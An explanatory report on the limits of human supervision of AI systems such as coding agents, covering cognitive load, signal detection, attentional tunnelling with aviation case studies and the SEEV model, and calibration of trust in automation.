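# Human Oversight of AI Under Cognitive Load: Attentional Tunnelling and Miscalibrated Trust

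## What a human supervisor of an AI system does, and what limits it

Human oversight of an AI system means that a person follows what the system does and can step in when something goes wrong. A common example is a software developer working with a coding agent, an AI program that writes code and runs commands on the developer's computer. Partway through a task, the agent stops and asks for permission to run a command or change some files, and the developer approves or refuses. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a typical moment in such work. Most of its 203 respondents used Claude Code, which is made by Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the agent can put dozens or hundreds of these decisions to a developer in a day, and many arrive while the developer is doing something else.

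The developer here is a human in the loop, a person who must review, approve or be able to stop what an automated system does. So is a radiologist who checks an AI reading of a scan, or an analyst who sorts alerts from a network monitor. This report calls all of them supervisors. Many AI systems are considered safe because they have a supervisor, and the European Union's AI Act requires one for high-risk uses. But supervisors have limited attention, and when they have too much to attend to, they are prone to two errors, attentional tunnelling and miscalibrated trust. Attentional tunnelling means staying with one source, explanation or task for longer than is optimal, given the expected loss from neglecting the others. Miscalibrated trust means trusting the system more, or less, than its reliability warrants.

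### Approving, monitoring and reviewing

An approver decides whether to allow each action before the system takes it. Nothing goes ahead without a person's consent, but the approver is regularly interrupted. A monitor lets the system work and steps in if something looks wrong. This avoids the regular interruptions, but the monitor must decide when to look without being prompted. A reviewer examines the work afterwards and can see the whole result, but by then any damage has been done.

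People move between these roles as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that newer users of Claude Code let it run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% among users with about 750 sessions of experience. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of the agent's turns among new users to around 9% among experienced ones. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving actions to monitoring them, not a loss of interest. That is plausible, but experienced users may also take on harder tasks, and people in the same data interrupted more often when tasks were hard. In August 2026, Anthropic pushed many more users in the same direction by making an automated check of each action the default on most individual and team plans.

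Reviewing finished code cannot simply replace approving an agent's actions. Wu and colleagues point out that a command can delete data, or an agent can expose a password by opening a file, without leaving any trace in the code. They also report that 69% of their respondents agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code that agents produce.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes real-time oversight, such as a radiologist correcting one patient's report, from systemic oversight, such as a developer tracking accuracy over many cases and retraining the model when it drifts. One person can do both. Limits on attention matter most in real-time oversight, where the system or the situation sets the pace.

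### From noticing to intervening

Whatever the role, Gaube and colleagues describe the job as a loop in which the supervisor monitors the system, assesses the risk, decides what to do, intervenes, and checks the result. Suppose an AI tool marks a bleed on a head scan. The radiologist notices that the marked region does not look like blood, understands that the error could lead to needless treatment, decides to override the tool, and changes the report.

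Noticing, understanding and intervening can each fail while the others work. A supervisor may fail to notice a problem because the relevant cue never appears on the screen, or appears among too many others. They may fail to intervene because they lack the authority, skill or time. Understanding is easy to confuse with noticing, and approval prompts show the difference. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) criticizes these prompts for displaying the command but not its effect on the user's files. Its example is "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains, so a developer can read the whole command and still not know what approving it would allow.

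Noticing and understanding together give a supervisor situation awareness. The most widely used model, published by the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley in 1995, divides it into three levels: perceiving the relevant elements of a situation, comprehending what they mean, and projecting what will happen next. For the developer, this means seeing the command, knowing what it would do at this point in the plan, and foreseeing what it might destroy. Deciding and intervening depend on situation awareness but are separate from it, since a supervisor can understand a situation fully and still choose badly.

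Automation tends to reduce this awareness. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed in 1983 that an automated system leaves its operator two general kinds of task, "to monitor" or "to take over". *Performance Monitoring Applied to System Supervision* uses her observation to explain why people lose track of systems they no longer run by hand. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) make the same argument about AI agents in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. They argue that an approver has to follow the agent's plan over many steps, remember its earlier actions, know its current state and goal, and anticipate unintended results, all while pursuing the task that the agent was meant to help with. Their position paper relies heavily on research into older kinds of automation, but its list of demands is still a fair description of the work.

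### Cognitive load and working memory

Cognitive load is the demand that current tasks place on a person's limited attention and working memory. It depends on the person as well as the task, so a queue of requests that an experienced engineer handles comfortably may overload a beginner.

Working memory is the store in which people hold and manipulate information for the task at hand. Superbia-Guimarães and Cowan (2026), in *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes*, put its capacity at about three or four items or well-learned chunks. A chunk is a group that memory treats as a single unit. For example, people who know the company IBM can remember the letters I, B and M as one chunk instead of three items. In earlier experiments that the paper reviews, people who could not silently rehearse recalled about three chunks, whether each chunk was a single word or a learned pair of words. Chunking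 accounts for much of the advantage of expertise. An engineer who recognises six commands as an ordinary software installation holds one chunk in mind, while a novice has to hold six.

The memory limit of four items does not by itself make the approver's list of demands impossible to meet. It comes from laboratory studies of memory for words, colours and shapes, whereas a developer can scroll back through a log. But scrolling back takes time, and the developer has to remember that there is something to look for. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 58% of developers rated tracking changes across files, sessions or agents as very or extremely demanding. Delegation had changed the work more than it had removed it. Half of all respondents said both that agents had reduced their workload and that at least five of ten supervision activities were very or extremely demanding.

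Load also depends on which tasks a person combines. Engineering psychologist Christopher Wickens's multiple resource theory holds that tasks compete for separate pools of mental resources as well as for a general one. *Effects of verbal tasks on driving simulator performance* sets out the model's four distinctions: perceiving and thinking versus choosing and carrying out a response, sight versus hearing, central versus peripheral vision, and spatial versus verbal material. The more resources two tasks share, the worse people should do at both. For example, reading an agent's explanation and writing to a colleague both require sight and language, so combining them should be harder than listening for a warning tone while studying a diagram.

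Fleming, Njoroge and colleagues (2024), in *Sensory modality and information domain contribute jointly to dual-task interference*, tested the idea on 20 young adults. Participants saw or heard a sequence of four stimuli and had to remember either its rhythm or its locations for five and a half seconds. On some trials they also had to judge the timing or position of other sounds during the wait. Errors on both tasks generally increased when the tasks shared a sense and a type of information, and interference peaked when both concerned the timing of sounds. *Visual-manual response selection produces dual-task interference in auditory-verbal memory encoding* describes an earlier experiment by the same group that did not support another of the theory's predictions. People memorised words while responding to either location words or arrows. The theory implies that the location words should have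 interfered more, but the group found no significant difference. Overlap is therefore a useful but rough guide to which tasks will interfere with each other.

Too little load also harms oversight. Since studies of radar operators in the 1940s, psychologists have known that people who watch for rare signals get worse at detecting them over time. *Underload on the Road*, which applies this research to drivers of partly automated cars, reports that most of the decline comes in the first 15 minutes and that it is more likely when the task is undemanding and the signals are rare. Psychologists disagree about the cause. Some theories hold that sustained watching exhausts mental resources. Others, which the review *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* groups as underload theories, hold that monotony bores people, who then shift their attention from the task to their own thoughts. People have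 sometimes done worse on an easy watching task alone than when they had a second task alongside it, which supports the boredom explanation. On either theory, a reliable AI system is hard to watch because it gives its supervisor long stretches with nothing to do.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

We can measure how well a supervisor does the job by counting the outcomes of their decisions. Signal detection theory, which grew out of research on perception, sorts these outcomes into four types. If an agent makes 1,000 requests and 20 are harmful, the base rate (the share of real problems among all the items the supervisor sees) is 2%.

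| | Supervisor rejects | Supervisor approves | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | 16 (hits) | 4 (misses) | 20 |
| Sound request | 49 (false alarms) | 931 (correct approvals) | 980 |

The miss rate is 4 in 20, or 20%, and the false-alarm rate is 49 in 980, or 5%. Three in four rejections fall on sound requests despite these respectable-looking rates, because sound requests are so much more common.

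Both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate matter. A test that scores only hits "rewards suspicion" (*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, 2026), since anyone can catch every harmful request by rejecting everything. The theory therefore separates sensitivity, which is how well the supervisor can tell harmful requests from sound ones, from the response threshold, which is how much evidence of a problem the supervisor needs before rejecting. Sensitivity, written d′, is z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z turns a proportion into a distance, in standard deviations, along a bell curve. For the table, this gives 0.84 − (−1.64), or about 2.5.

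The same supervisor could become more reluctant to reject without any change in sensitivity. If this higher threshold lowers the false-alarm rate from 5% to 1%, the hit rate drops from 80% to about 56%, so false alarms fall from 49 to about 10 and misses rise from 4 to about 9. AI advice can also move the threshold. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that when an analyst starts from a system's recommendation, how much evidence seems sufficient depends on whether it matches the recommendation, and this affects which errors the analyst makes.

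Where the threshold ought to sit depends on the base rate and on what each outcome is worth, a relation that *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) uses to model people working with automated classifiers. In the standard formula, a supervisor should reject once the evidence favours "harmful" over "sound" by a factor of at least

(sound requests ÷ harmful requests) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss).

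In the table the first ratio is 980 to 20, or 49. If a miss were only as bad as a false alarm, the supervisor should demand evidence that favours harm by 49 to 1. If a miss were 49 times as bad, any evidence that favoured harm would be enough. The threshold is hard to set for AI systems because their worst problems are often both rare, which justifies a high threshold, and grave, which justifies a low one.

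Base rates also make approval counts hard to interpret. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts and suspects that many click by reflex, which may well be true. But if 2% of requests were harmful, a perfect supervisor would approve 98%, and one who approved everything without reading would approve 100%. Only the miss rate, the share of harmful requests approved, would reliably distinguish the two, and measuring it requires knowing which requests were harmful.

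### A hundred minutes of work in an hour

All of this assumes that the supervisor has enough time to check the system's output. Suppose 50 items arrive every hour and a careful check takes two minutes. Each hour then brings 100 minutes of work. The supervisor can check 30 items carefully and let 20 through unchecked, or check all 50 in 72 seconds each. If the supervisor postpones the 20 instead, 160 items will be waiting after an eight-hour day, which is more than five hours' work.

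Which plan is better depends on how much a hurried check misses. If a careful check catches 80% of real problems, 30 careful checks on randomly chosen items catch 80% of 60%, or 48% of all problems. Spreading the time over all 50 items is then better only if a 72-second check catches more than 48%. Choosing the items well can be better than either plan. If the supervisor can identify 20 items that together contain only a tenth of the problems, and skips those, the 30 careful checks catch 72%.

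Real alert queues can be far too long for one person to review. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) cites a 2023 industry survey in which security teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day, could not act on 67% of them, and judged 83% to be false. At two minutes each, a day's alerts would take one person about 149 hours. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described abandoning the review of permission requests because of time pressure, fatigue or the volume of information.

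A supervisor who cannot check everything has to choose where to spend limited time, and both attentional tunnelling and miscalibrated trust make those choices worse. A supervisor who tunnels on one puzzling item for twenty minutes does not notice that the same time would have allowed ten careful checks elsewhere. Trust determines how many items go unchecked. A supervisor who trusts the system too much misses real problems, while one who trusts it too little spends scarce minutes on items that didn't need checking.

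## Attentional tunnelling: attention held too long on one thing

The crash of Eastern Air Lines Flight 401 in December 1972 is the standard example of attentional tunnelling. As the airliner approached Miami, the light that confirms the nose wheel is down did not come on. The crew broke off the landing, climbed to 2,000 feet, engaged the autopilot and tried to fix the light. They then unintentionally disengaged the part of the autopilot that held their altitude. An alert sounded as the aircraft descended, but nobody reacted, and it crashed into the Everglades, killing about 100 people. The wheel had been down, and the light had failed because its bulbs had burned out. *A Touchpad-Based Method for Inducing Attentional Tunneling* (Begault, Christopher and colleagues, 2016) cites the official investigation and attributes the accident to the crew's preoccupation with the landing gear.

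In *Attentional Tunneling and Task Management*, Wickens (2005) defines tunnelling as attention that stays on one thing for "longer than optimal", and Begault and colleagues also use his definition. That thing can be a source of information, a theory about what has gone wrong, or a goal.

Because the object of attention can be a hypothesis or a goal, someone can tunnel while looking in many places. A developer who has decided that a failing test comes from a network fault may open a dozen files and search each one only for network problems. One of the Eastern crew climbed down below the cockpit to look for the nose wheel, but the crew still had a single goal, to find out whether the wheel was down.

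Under this definition, tunnelling also depends on how long attention stays on one thing. In 1978 a United Airlines crew circled near Portland, Oregon, with a landing-gear fault until the aircraft ran out of fuel. The captain was right to attend to the fault when it first appeared, but his mistake was to stay focused on it when the falling fuel level should have drawn more of his attention.

### Judging "longer than optimal" without hindsight

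After a crash, it is easy to see which instrument the crew should have been watching. If Eastern's autopilot had held its altitude, the time the crew spent on the light might have looked like diligence. This makes "longer than optimal" seem like a judgment that can be justified only by knowing the outcome.

The definition escapes this objection, at least in principle, because it refers to expected cost: the chance that something will go wrong elsewhere, multiplied by the harm it would do. A person can estimate both beforehand. Suppose a developer is debugging one agent's code while a second agent works unattended. The second agent goes wrong about once in 1,000 minutes, each minute before the developer notices adds ten minutes of repairs, and a glance at it costs half a minute. If the developer looks every T minutes, a fault goes unnoticed for T/2 minutes on average, so the expected loss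 per minute of work is

0.001 × 10 × T/2 + 0.5/T = 0.005T + 0.5/T.

The loss is smallest, at 6 minutes an hour, when T is 10 minutes. A developer who checks the second agent only every 40 minutes loses about 13 minutes an hour. That developer is tunnelling even on a day when the second agent does nothing wrong, while a developer who checks every 10 minutes is not tunnelling even if a fault occurs just after a check.

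Psychologists can apply the same standard to eye movements. Wickens, Gutzwiller and Santamaria (2015), in *Discrete task switching in overload*, describe a model that calculates where a person should look to gather the most important information. They report that experts come closer to this optimum than less skilled people do.

The objection is still partly valid where nobody knows the inputs. Investigators seldom have an agreed failure rate for whatever the crew neglected, and knowing the outcome may inflate their estimate of it. Eastern 401 is a clear case because a rough estimate is enough. Losing altitude unnoticed is fatal, checking the altimeter takes a second or two, and there were enough people in the cockpit for one to keep watching. It is much harder to settle whether a code reviewer should have left a suspicious file after five minutes or fifteen.

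Experimenters rarely calculate an optimum. According to the doctoral dissertation *A Comparison of Compellingness Versus Difficulty in Attentional Tunneling Effects* (2025), the two most common measures are whether a person misses a rare event and whether they do worse on their other tasks. A miss alone is weak evidence of tunnelling, since someone who divides their attention perfectly will still miss things. The evidence is stronger if people miss the same kind of event more often with one display or workload than with another. Some engineers also leave the optimum out of the definition. In *Benefits of Zero-Phase or Linear Phase Filters to Design Multiscale Entropy* (2024), Grivel, Berthelot and colleagues try to detect tunnelling from recorded data and treat it as a state in which pilots cannot detect visual alarms because they are concentrating on their task. This is easier to measure,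 but it would include a pilot who was right to concentrate.

### Related failures of attention

Inattentional blindness is the failure to see something visible but unexpected while attending to something else. In the best-known demonstration, published by Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris in 1999, people counting passes in a film of a basketball game often failed to notice a person in a gorilla suit walking among the players. Inattentional deafness is the equivalent for sound, as when a controller working out an aircraft's heading does not hear an alarm.

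Both terms describe a failure to perceive, whereas tunnelling describes how someone distributes attention over time. The viewers who missed the gorilla had not stayed on their task for too long, because they were doing what the experimenters had asked. An engineer who silences an alarm and goes back to the same puzzle may be tunnelling even though they heard the alarm.

Psychologists call the decline in detection over a long watch the vigilance decrement. When a radar operator misses a faint blip after half an hour of empty screen, their attention has faded, whereas in tunnelling it is stuck on one thing. Distraction is closer to the reverse of tunnelling, because attention moves too easily, as when a reviewer leaves a risky change half-reviewed to answer a chat message.

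Confirmation bias affects how people search for and weigh evidence. A doctor who suspects pneumonia, for example, may read an ambiguous X-ray as support for that diagnosis. Attentional tunnelling can keep the same doctor from thinking of a blood clot at all, and so from ordering the test for one. The two errors often occur together, and when a diagnosis is wrong it may be impossible to tell which one caused the mistake.

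### How the SEEV model predicts where people look

SEEV is a model of how people divide their gaze among the parts of a scene. Its name stands for four influences. Salience is how much a place stands out from its background. Effort is the work of moving the eyes or head to it. Expectancy is how likely the person is to find new information there. Value is the importance of the task that the place serves, multiplied by how relevant the place is to that task. The model adds these together, with effort counting against:

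attractiveness = s × salience − f × effort + x × expectancy + v × value,

where s, f, x and v are weights. The simulated eye then moves to each place, or stays where it is, in proportion to how attractive that place is compared with the others.

*Identifying Black Swans in NextGen* (Wickens, Hooey and colleagues, 2009) gives model settings that show how a cockpit display can draw attention away from the window. The paper models flying with and without a highway-in-the-sky display, which shows the planned route in perspective as a path to follow. With the display, the instrument carrying it had an expectancy and a value of 1.0 each, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the view outside had 0.3 for each. Without the display, the instrument's expectancy was 0.3 and its value was 0.4, and the value of the outside view rose to 0.5.

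This example compares only these two places, sets all weights to 1, and at first leaves out salience and effort. With the display, the instrument scores 2.0 and the window 0.6, so the window receives 0.6 ÷ 2.6, or 23%, of the pilot's looks. Without the display, it receives 0.8 ÷ 1.5, or 53%. If the effort of looking up subtracts 0.2 from the window's score, its share with the display drops to 0.4 ÷ 2.4, or 17%. A flash outside that added 0.6 for salience would then raise it to 1.0 ÷ 3.0, or 33%. The full model includes many more instruments, so these shares only illustrate the arithmetic.

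SEEV is good at predicting where pilots look. Wickens and colleagues report that it accounted for more than 90% of the variance in how long pilots looked at different areas in studies of light aircraft, and for 75% in a Boeing 747 simulator.

But looking is only part of noticing. N-SEEV (the N stands for noticing) uses SEEV to move a simulated eye around the scene, then introduces an event, such as another aircraft on the runway. The event has its own salience, expectancy and value. The farther it is from where the eye is at that moment, the longer the predicted time to notice it. If the eye has not reached the event within 7.5 seconds, the model counts a miss. Wickens and colleagues ran each scenario 1,000 times to predict its miss rate.

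A simplified calculation shows how easily someone can miss an event in a place they rarely look. The model allows two looks a second, or 15 in 7.5 seconds. If each look had an independent 10% chance of landing on the right place, the chance of missing the event would be 0.9^15, or about 21%. With a 5% chance per look, it would be about 46%.

### Why people stay with one task

People also have to move their attention between tasks, and they are somewhat reluctant to do so. Wickens, Gutzwiller and Santamaria combined 25 estimates from experiments in which people could continue with a task or switch to another. People chose to continue about 60% of the time.

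A preference of that size would not cause tunnelling by itself. Someone who stays with a probability of 60% at each choice will switch after 2.5 choices on average. For the average to reach 20 choices, the probability would have to be 95%. The same researchers suggest that heavy load can make people more likely to stay, because switching itself takes effort. One example they give is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where operators were so engaged in diagnosing a fault that they missed a critical indicator. This is plausible but not well tested, since many of the experiments did not truly overload anyone.

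A task's importance seems to affect people's attention less than it should. *Time Sharing Between Robotics and Process Control*, which tested a model of these choices, found that people spent longer on harder tasks and that a task's priority did not affect how they divided their attention. If that holds more widely, telling supervisors which task matters most will not be enough to make them switch to it from a difficult one.

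### The causes that Wickens reviewed

Wickens reviewed evidence on four conditions that produce tunnelling: the location of head-up displays, compelling three-dimensional displays, fault management and complacency.

A head-up display projects flight information onto glass in front of the pilot, who can then read it without looking away from the scene outside. Pilots who use one can still be slow to respond to important things outside, such as an aircraft on the runway. *Object-Based Attention and Cognitive Tunneling* (Jarmasz, Herdman and Johannsdottir, 2005) discusses one possible reason, which is that people perceive the projected symbols as a single object and attend to it separately from what lies beyond. If so, placing two things along the same line of sight does not ensure that a person will take in both.

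The evidence against compelling displays is more mixed. Researchers have worried that a realistic picture of the route ahead would absorb pilots, but Iani and Wickens (2007), in *Factors Affecting Task Management in Aviation*, found the opposite in one experiment. Forty pilots flew simulated approaches with either such a pathway display or separate instruments, and on the last approach a storm on their electronic map changed direction. Of those with the pathway, 60% noticed the change without help from air traffic control, compared with 20% of the others. The pathway also made flying much easier, which probably left pilots with attention to spare. Those who used it strayed an average of 15 metres from the route, compared with 203 metres for those without it.

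This result does not show that pathway displays are harmless, because the storm appeared on the same screen as the pathway and most of the concern is about events outside the window. Iani and Wickens also warn against circular reasoning, in which researchers call a display compelling because people fail to look away from it, then explain that failure by saying the display is compelling.

Fault management means finding and fixing something that has gone wrong, which is what the crews in Florida and Oregon were doing. It combines a hard problem with a strong reason to keep working on it. In one N-SEEV simulation, a simulated pilot who had to monitor a traffic display missed 52% of very surprising events outside. When Wickens and colleagues added the demands of dealing with an engine failure, the predicted rate rose to 83%. They represented those demands by narrowing the simulated field of view,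 so the simulation calculated the effects of narrowed attention but did not test whether faults cause it.

*A Comparison of Compellingness Versus Difficulty in Attentional Tunneling Effects* provides experimental support. It varied both factors in a set of computer tasks that people performed at the same time. Difficulty influenced tunnelling more than a compelling display did. People did worst on the competing task when the main task was both difficult and compelling, and this combination also worsened their response to a rare event at the end of the session. This suggests that a difficult bug is more likely than an attractive interface to cause tunnelling in a developer.

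Complacency means checking an automated system less often than its failure rate and the stakes call for. It contributes to attentional tunnelling by making the neglected part of the task seem safe to ignore. The Eastern crew, for example, believed the autopilot was holding their altitude.

### What pilots miss in simulators

Wickens and colleagues pooled results from 25 studies in realistic flight simulators to estimate how often trained people miss unexpected events. The events included aircraft on the runway, radio towers near the flight path and warning lights on the instrument panel. On average, pilots missed 32% of them. *Predicting the unpredictable* (Hooey, Wickens and colleagues, 2009), a companion analysis of largely the same research, points out that all the events were clearly visible, so pilots could have detected them if they had expected them and looked in the right place.

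| Events compared | Pilots missed | Pilots missed |
|---|---|---|
| All events | 48% of first events | 29% of later events |
| All events | 39% in the cockpit | 29% outside |
| Events outside | 50% of first events | 23% of later events |
| Events in the cockpit | 41% of first events | 41% of later events |
| Events outside | 36% with a head-up display | 27% without |
| First events outside | 55% with a pathway display | 33% without |

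"First" here means the first or only unexpected event that a pilot met in the experiment, which came as a surprise. Pilots who had already met one knew that something could go wrong, and they missed less than half as many of the events outside the cockpit. This fits SEEV, in which people look more often where they expect something to happen. There was no such difference for events inside the cockpit, which is harder to explain. Hooey and colleagues suggest that pilots know from experience that instruments give warnings, so the first warning in a simulator does not surprise them much.

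The pathway display provides the best evidence of tunnelling in the table, because it gave pilots something absorbing to look at inside the cockpit while the event took place outside. The head-up display results are less consistent. Pilots with a head-up display missed more events outside the cockpit, but the display made no significant difference to how many they missed inside it. For first events in any location, they missed fewer than pilots without one (37% against 48%). That difference was not significant, and the comparison group included several studies with pathway displays, which may have raised its miss rate.

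These percentages rest on less data than one might expect from the number of studies. The researchers sorted events by phase of flight, expectancy, location and the presence of each display, which makes 64 combinations. Several combinations had few or no data, so the researchers added up misses and events across studies that also differed in other ways. The highest miss rate for any phase of flight, 50% during departure, comes from one study of eight pilots. The researchers also accepted results as significant at the 10% level instead of the usual 5%. Many of the studies tested pilots flying alone. A second pilot would presumably catch some of what the first one missed, although the Eastern crew shows that several people together can still miss things.

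Wickens and colleagues then tested N-SEEV against six of the pooled miss rates. The predictions correlated with the observed rates at r = 0.73. All six were within 14 percentage points of the observed rate, and four were within 7. That is a respectable result for a model developed on other data, but with only six points, a correlation of 0.73 falls short of the usual 5% significance level. They also say they chose the 7.5-second limit partly because it gave the best correlation with these same miss rates, so the test was not fully independent. The model also underestimated how much worse pilots do when an event is a complete surprise, which is the case that matters most for a supervisor who has never seen the system fail.

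### Alarms that people do not hear

A pilot who misses a light may have been looking elsewhere. Sound reaches people wherever they are looking, so missing an audible alarm is better evidence of a lack of attention.

Causse, Imbert and colleagues (2016), in *The Role of Cognitive and Perceptual Loads in Inattentional Deafness*, had 20 students guide aircraft through a corridor in an air traffic control simulation. The students also had to click on visual alerts beside other aircraft around the edge of the screen. Meanwhile they heard a tone every few seconds, and one tone in five was a higher-pitched "alarm" that they had to report by pressing a button. They missed 28.76% of the alarms when guiding one aircraft and 46.21% when guiding two. When their only task was to listen for the tones, they missed 2%.

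Guiding a second aircraft raised cognitive load, because the students had to work out headings in their heads and switch between the two aircraft. The experimenters varied perceptual load separately by adding up to 21 stationary aircraft around the edge, while keeping the number of visual alerts the same. This made no difference to how many alarms the students missed, even though eye tracking confirmed that they looked at the extra aircraft. The mental work mattered more than how much was on the screen. An earlier version of the simulation, in which the computer supplied the headings, supports this, as people missed only about 6% of the tones under high load.

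The second aircraft always arrived halfway through a scenario, so the students might have missed more alarms in the second half because they were getting tired. Giraudet, St-Louis and colleagues (2015), in *P300 Event-Related Potential as an Indicator of Inattentional Deafness?*, had already avoided this problem by mixing easy and hard trials at random. Their 15 participants decided whether an aircraft could land and reported any alarm tones. They missed 21.7% of alarms on easy trials, 31.9% on hard ones, and 3.0% when they could ignore the landing task. The miss rate did not change significantly from the beginning to the end of the session, so fatigue is unlikely to explain the effect of load.

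In both experiments, people under high load missed more alarms, but their rate of false alarms did not change. In signal detection terms, their sensitivity fell. If they had only become more reluctant to press the button, their false alarms should have declined too. Giraudet and colleagues also recorded brain activity. An early response to the alarm tones, which reflects basic processing of sound, stayed the same under load, while a later response associated with attention shrank. The brain apparently registered the sound but had fewer resources to process it further.

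These people may not have been tunnelling in Wickens's sense. Both experiments displayed a running score for the main task, and missing an alarm lost no points. Someone who ignored the tones to guide the aircraft well may have been dividing their attention sensibly. Begault and colleagues deliberately used this kind of incentive to induce tunnelling, giving people feedback on a visual memory task but none on the sounds they were supposed to detect. The alarm experiments therefore show that mental work can stop people from noticing a clear signal, but not that they gave the work more attention than it deserved.

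Momentary lapses in attention may instead have caused some of the missed alarms. Causse and colleagues found that the students' pupils were smaller just before the alarms they missed, which is a sign of such a lapse. Even busy people can lose focus for a second or two, and a count of missed alarms doesn't distinguish these lapses from intense concentration on something else.

Researchers also disagree about perceptual load. In a 2011 experiment by James Macdonald and Nilli Lavie, 79% of people failed to notice a tone while making a difficult visual comparison, significantly more than during an easy one. Causse and colleagues suspect that the difficult task, comparing the lengths of lines, demanded mental effort as well as close looking. Lavie's load theory, which Begault and colleagues summarise, holds that irrelevant stimuli intrude less when the main task is perceptually demanding but more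 when it fills working memory. But an alarm is relevant, and someone with a full working memory may be both easier to distract and worse at responding to what matters.

In *Improving auditory alarm sensitivity during simulated aeronautical decision-making*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2025) gave 84 students a demanding landing task with occasional alarms, along with several working memory tests. One test measured how well students could update what they held in mind by having them compare each new letter and location with those from two steps earlier. Students who did better on this test also caught more alarms (r = 0.449). The number of letters or locations they could store had no significant linear relationship with catching alarms. This would make sense if noticing an alarm depends more on managing attention between two tasks than on how much a person can hold in memory. But the students were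 not pilots, and a correlation cannot show that better updating caused them to catch more alarms.

Zhang, Yang and Li (2025), in *Attentional Selection and Allocation to Alarm Signals in Complex Environments*, studied visual alarms that people can deal with only after finishing another task. In their second experiment, the 49 participants in the final analysis solved a spatial puzzle and then searched a ring of shapes for the target that represented the alarm. They responded more slowly after a harder puzzle, although their accuracy did not reliably fall. A demanding task can evidently slow people even after it ends, so a supervisor who has put a problem aside to deal with an alarm may still need extra time to respond.

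### From cockpits to text and code

The closest evidence on reading comes from text messages in cockpits. Hooey and colleagues combined studies in which air traffic control sent pilots faulty instructions. Pilots missed 69% of the errors when the instructions came only as text, 38% when they came as text and speech, and 33% when they came only as speech. The speech-only figure comes from a single study of 18 people.

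The kind of error also mattered. Some instructions were impossible, such as an order to climb to an altitude below the current one. Pilots missed 54% of these when they were shown only as text, and adding speech made no significant difference. Others were possible but wrong, such as permission to turn onto a taxiway that another aircraft was using. Pilots missed 85% of these when they were shown only as text and 50% when they also heard them. A harmful command from an AI agent usually resembles the taxiway error, since it is valid in itself and wrong only because of something elsewhere. But the pilots may well have read the text attentively and not understood what was wrong with it, which would not be a failure of attention.

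The main difficulty in applying cockpit results to code is that the simulator studies mostly used events with a sudden, unmistakable onset, and Hooey and colleagues left out any that required pilots to combine several cues. Code reviewers often have to combine cues, for example when a change in one file is safe only if another file does what the change's author assumed. A reviewer can look at the faulty line for a full minute without noticing the fault. N-SEEV mainly predicts whether someone will look at the right place in time, so it would not help much here.

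The results apply better to a developer who is watching several agents at once. Each agent's window is then like a cockpit instrument, because new information arrives at some rate, missing it has consequences, and the developer has to decide how often to look. If SEEV holds here, a window that rarely changes and gives a poor view of a high-stakes task will get too little attention, particularly while another agent is presenting a difficult problem. The simulator miss rates should not be applied to developers, because the pilots had seconds to react, whereas a developer can often stop an agent, reread its log or come back later, at least until the agent does something irreversible.

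Developers may be most at risk from staying with a wrong explanation for too long, because debugging consists largely of forming and testing explanations. We learn least about this kind of tunnelling from these experiments. The cockpit studies counted missed lights, sounds, aircraft and instructions, and those counts don't measure how long a person holds on to a mistaken explanation.

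## Trust calibration: matching reliance to what a system can do

When supervisors cannot check everything, trust guides which outputs they accept without checking. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define trust as an attitude, the expectation that a person or system will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Reliance is behaviour, such as approving a command without reading it. Reliability is the share of a system's outputs that are correct under given conditions.

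### When trust and reliance come apart

People tend to rely on systems they trust, but reliance does not prove trust, because people may also rely on a system when they lack the time to check it. Suppose a security analyst has 200 alerts to clear in a four-hour shift, and an AI tool has labelled each one harmless or suspicious. Last week the tool dismissed a real intrusion, and the analyst now believes that about one label in five is wrong. A proper check takes five minutes, so the analyst can check 48 alerts and has to accept the tool's label on the other 152. The activity log would record 76% reliance even though the analyst distrusts the tool.

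Raees and Papangelis (2026) mention in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that people may have to rely on a system they do not trust highly. People also sometimes trust a system without relying on it. For example, a developer may be confident that an agent could rename a variable correctly, but do it by hand because typing the instruction would take longer.

Lee and See explain why trust and behaviour can differ using a framework from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour. Trust is an attitude, and time, workload and effort can all affect whether people act on it. Approval counts are therefore a poor measure of trust, and trust questionnaires don't reliably predict what people will do when they are busy.

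### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See describe three ways in which trust can match, or fail to match, what a system can do.

Calibration is the overall match between a person's trust in a system and the system's capabilities. In overtrust, trust exceeds those capabilities, and in undertrust (which Lee and See call distrust) it falls short of them.

Resolution is how much trust changes when reliability changes. If an update cuts an agent's success rate from 95% to 70% and a developer's trust falls only from 85% to 82%, that trust has poor resolution.

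Specificity is how closely trust is tied to particular parts of a system and particular times. Someone with high functional specificity trusts an agent to write tests but not to change a database. Someone with high temporal specificity notices when the agent becomes less dependable one afternoon, while another person would keep trusting it based on its record over the past year. Specific trust can still have poor resolution. A developer might judge the agent's tests and database work separately, but rate them two points apart when the real gap is fifty.

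These distinctions matter because trust can be well calibrated on average and still be wrong for every kind of work. Suppose an agent produces 1,000 pieces of work, and a developer expects 85% of each kind to be correct.

| Kind of work | Pieces | Actually correct | Developer's trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine edits | 800 | 760 (95%) | 85% |
| Database changes | 200 | 90 (45%) | 85% |
| All work | 1,000 | 850 (85%) | 85% |

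This developer undertrusts the routine edits by ten points and overtrusts the database changes by forty. A researcher who looked only at how often the agent was right overall would conclude that the developer's trust was perfectly calibrated.

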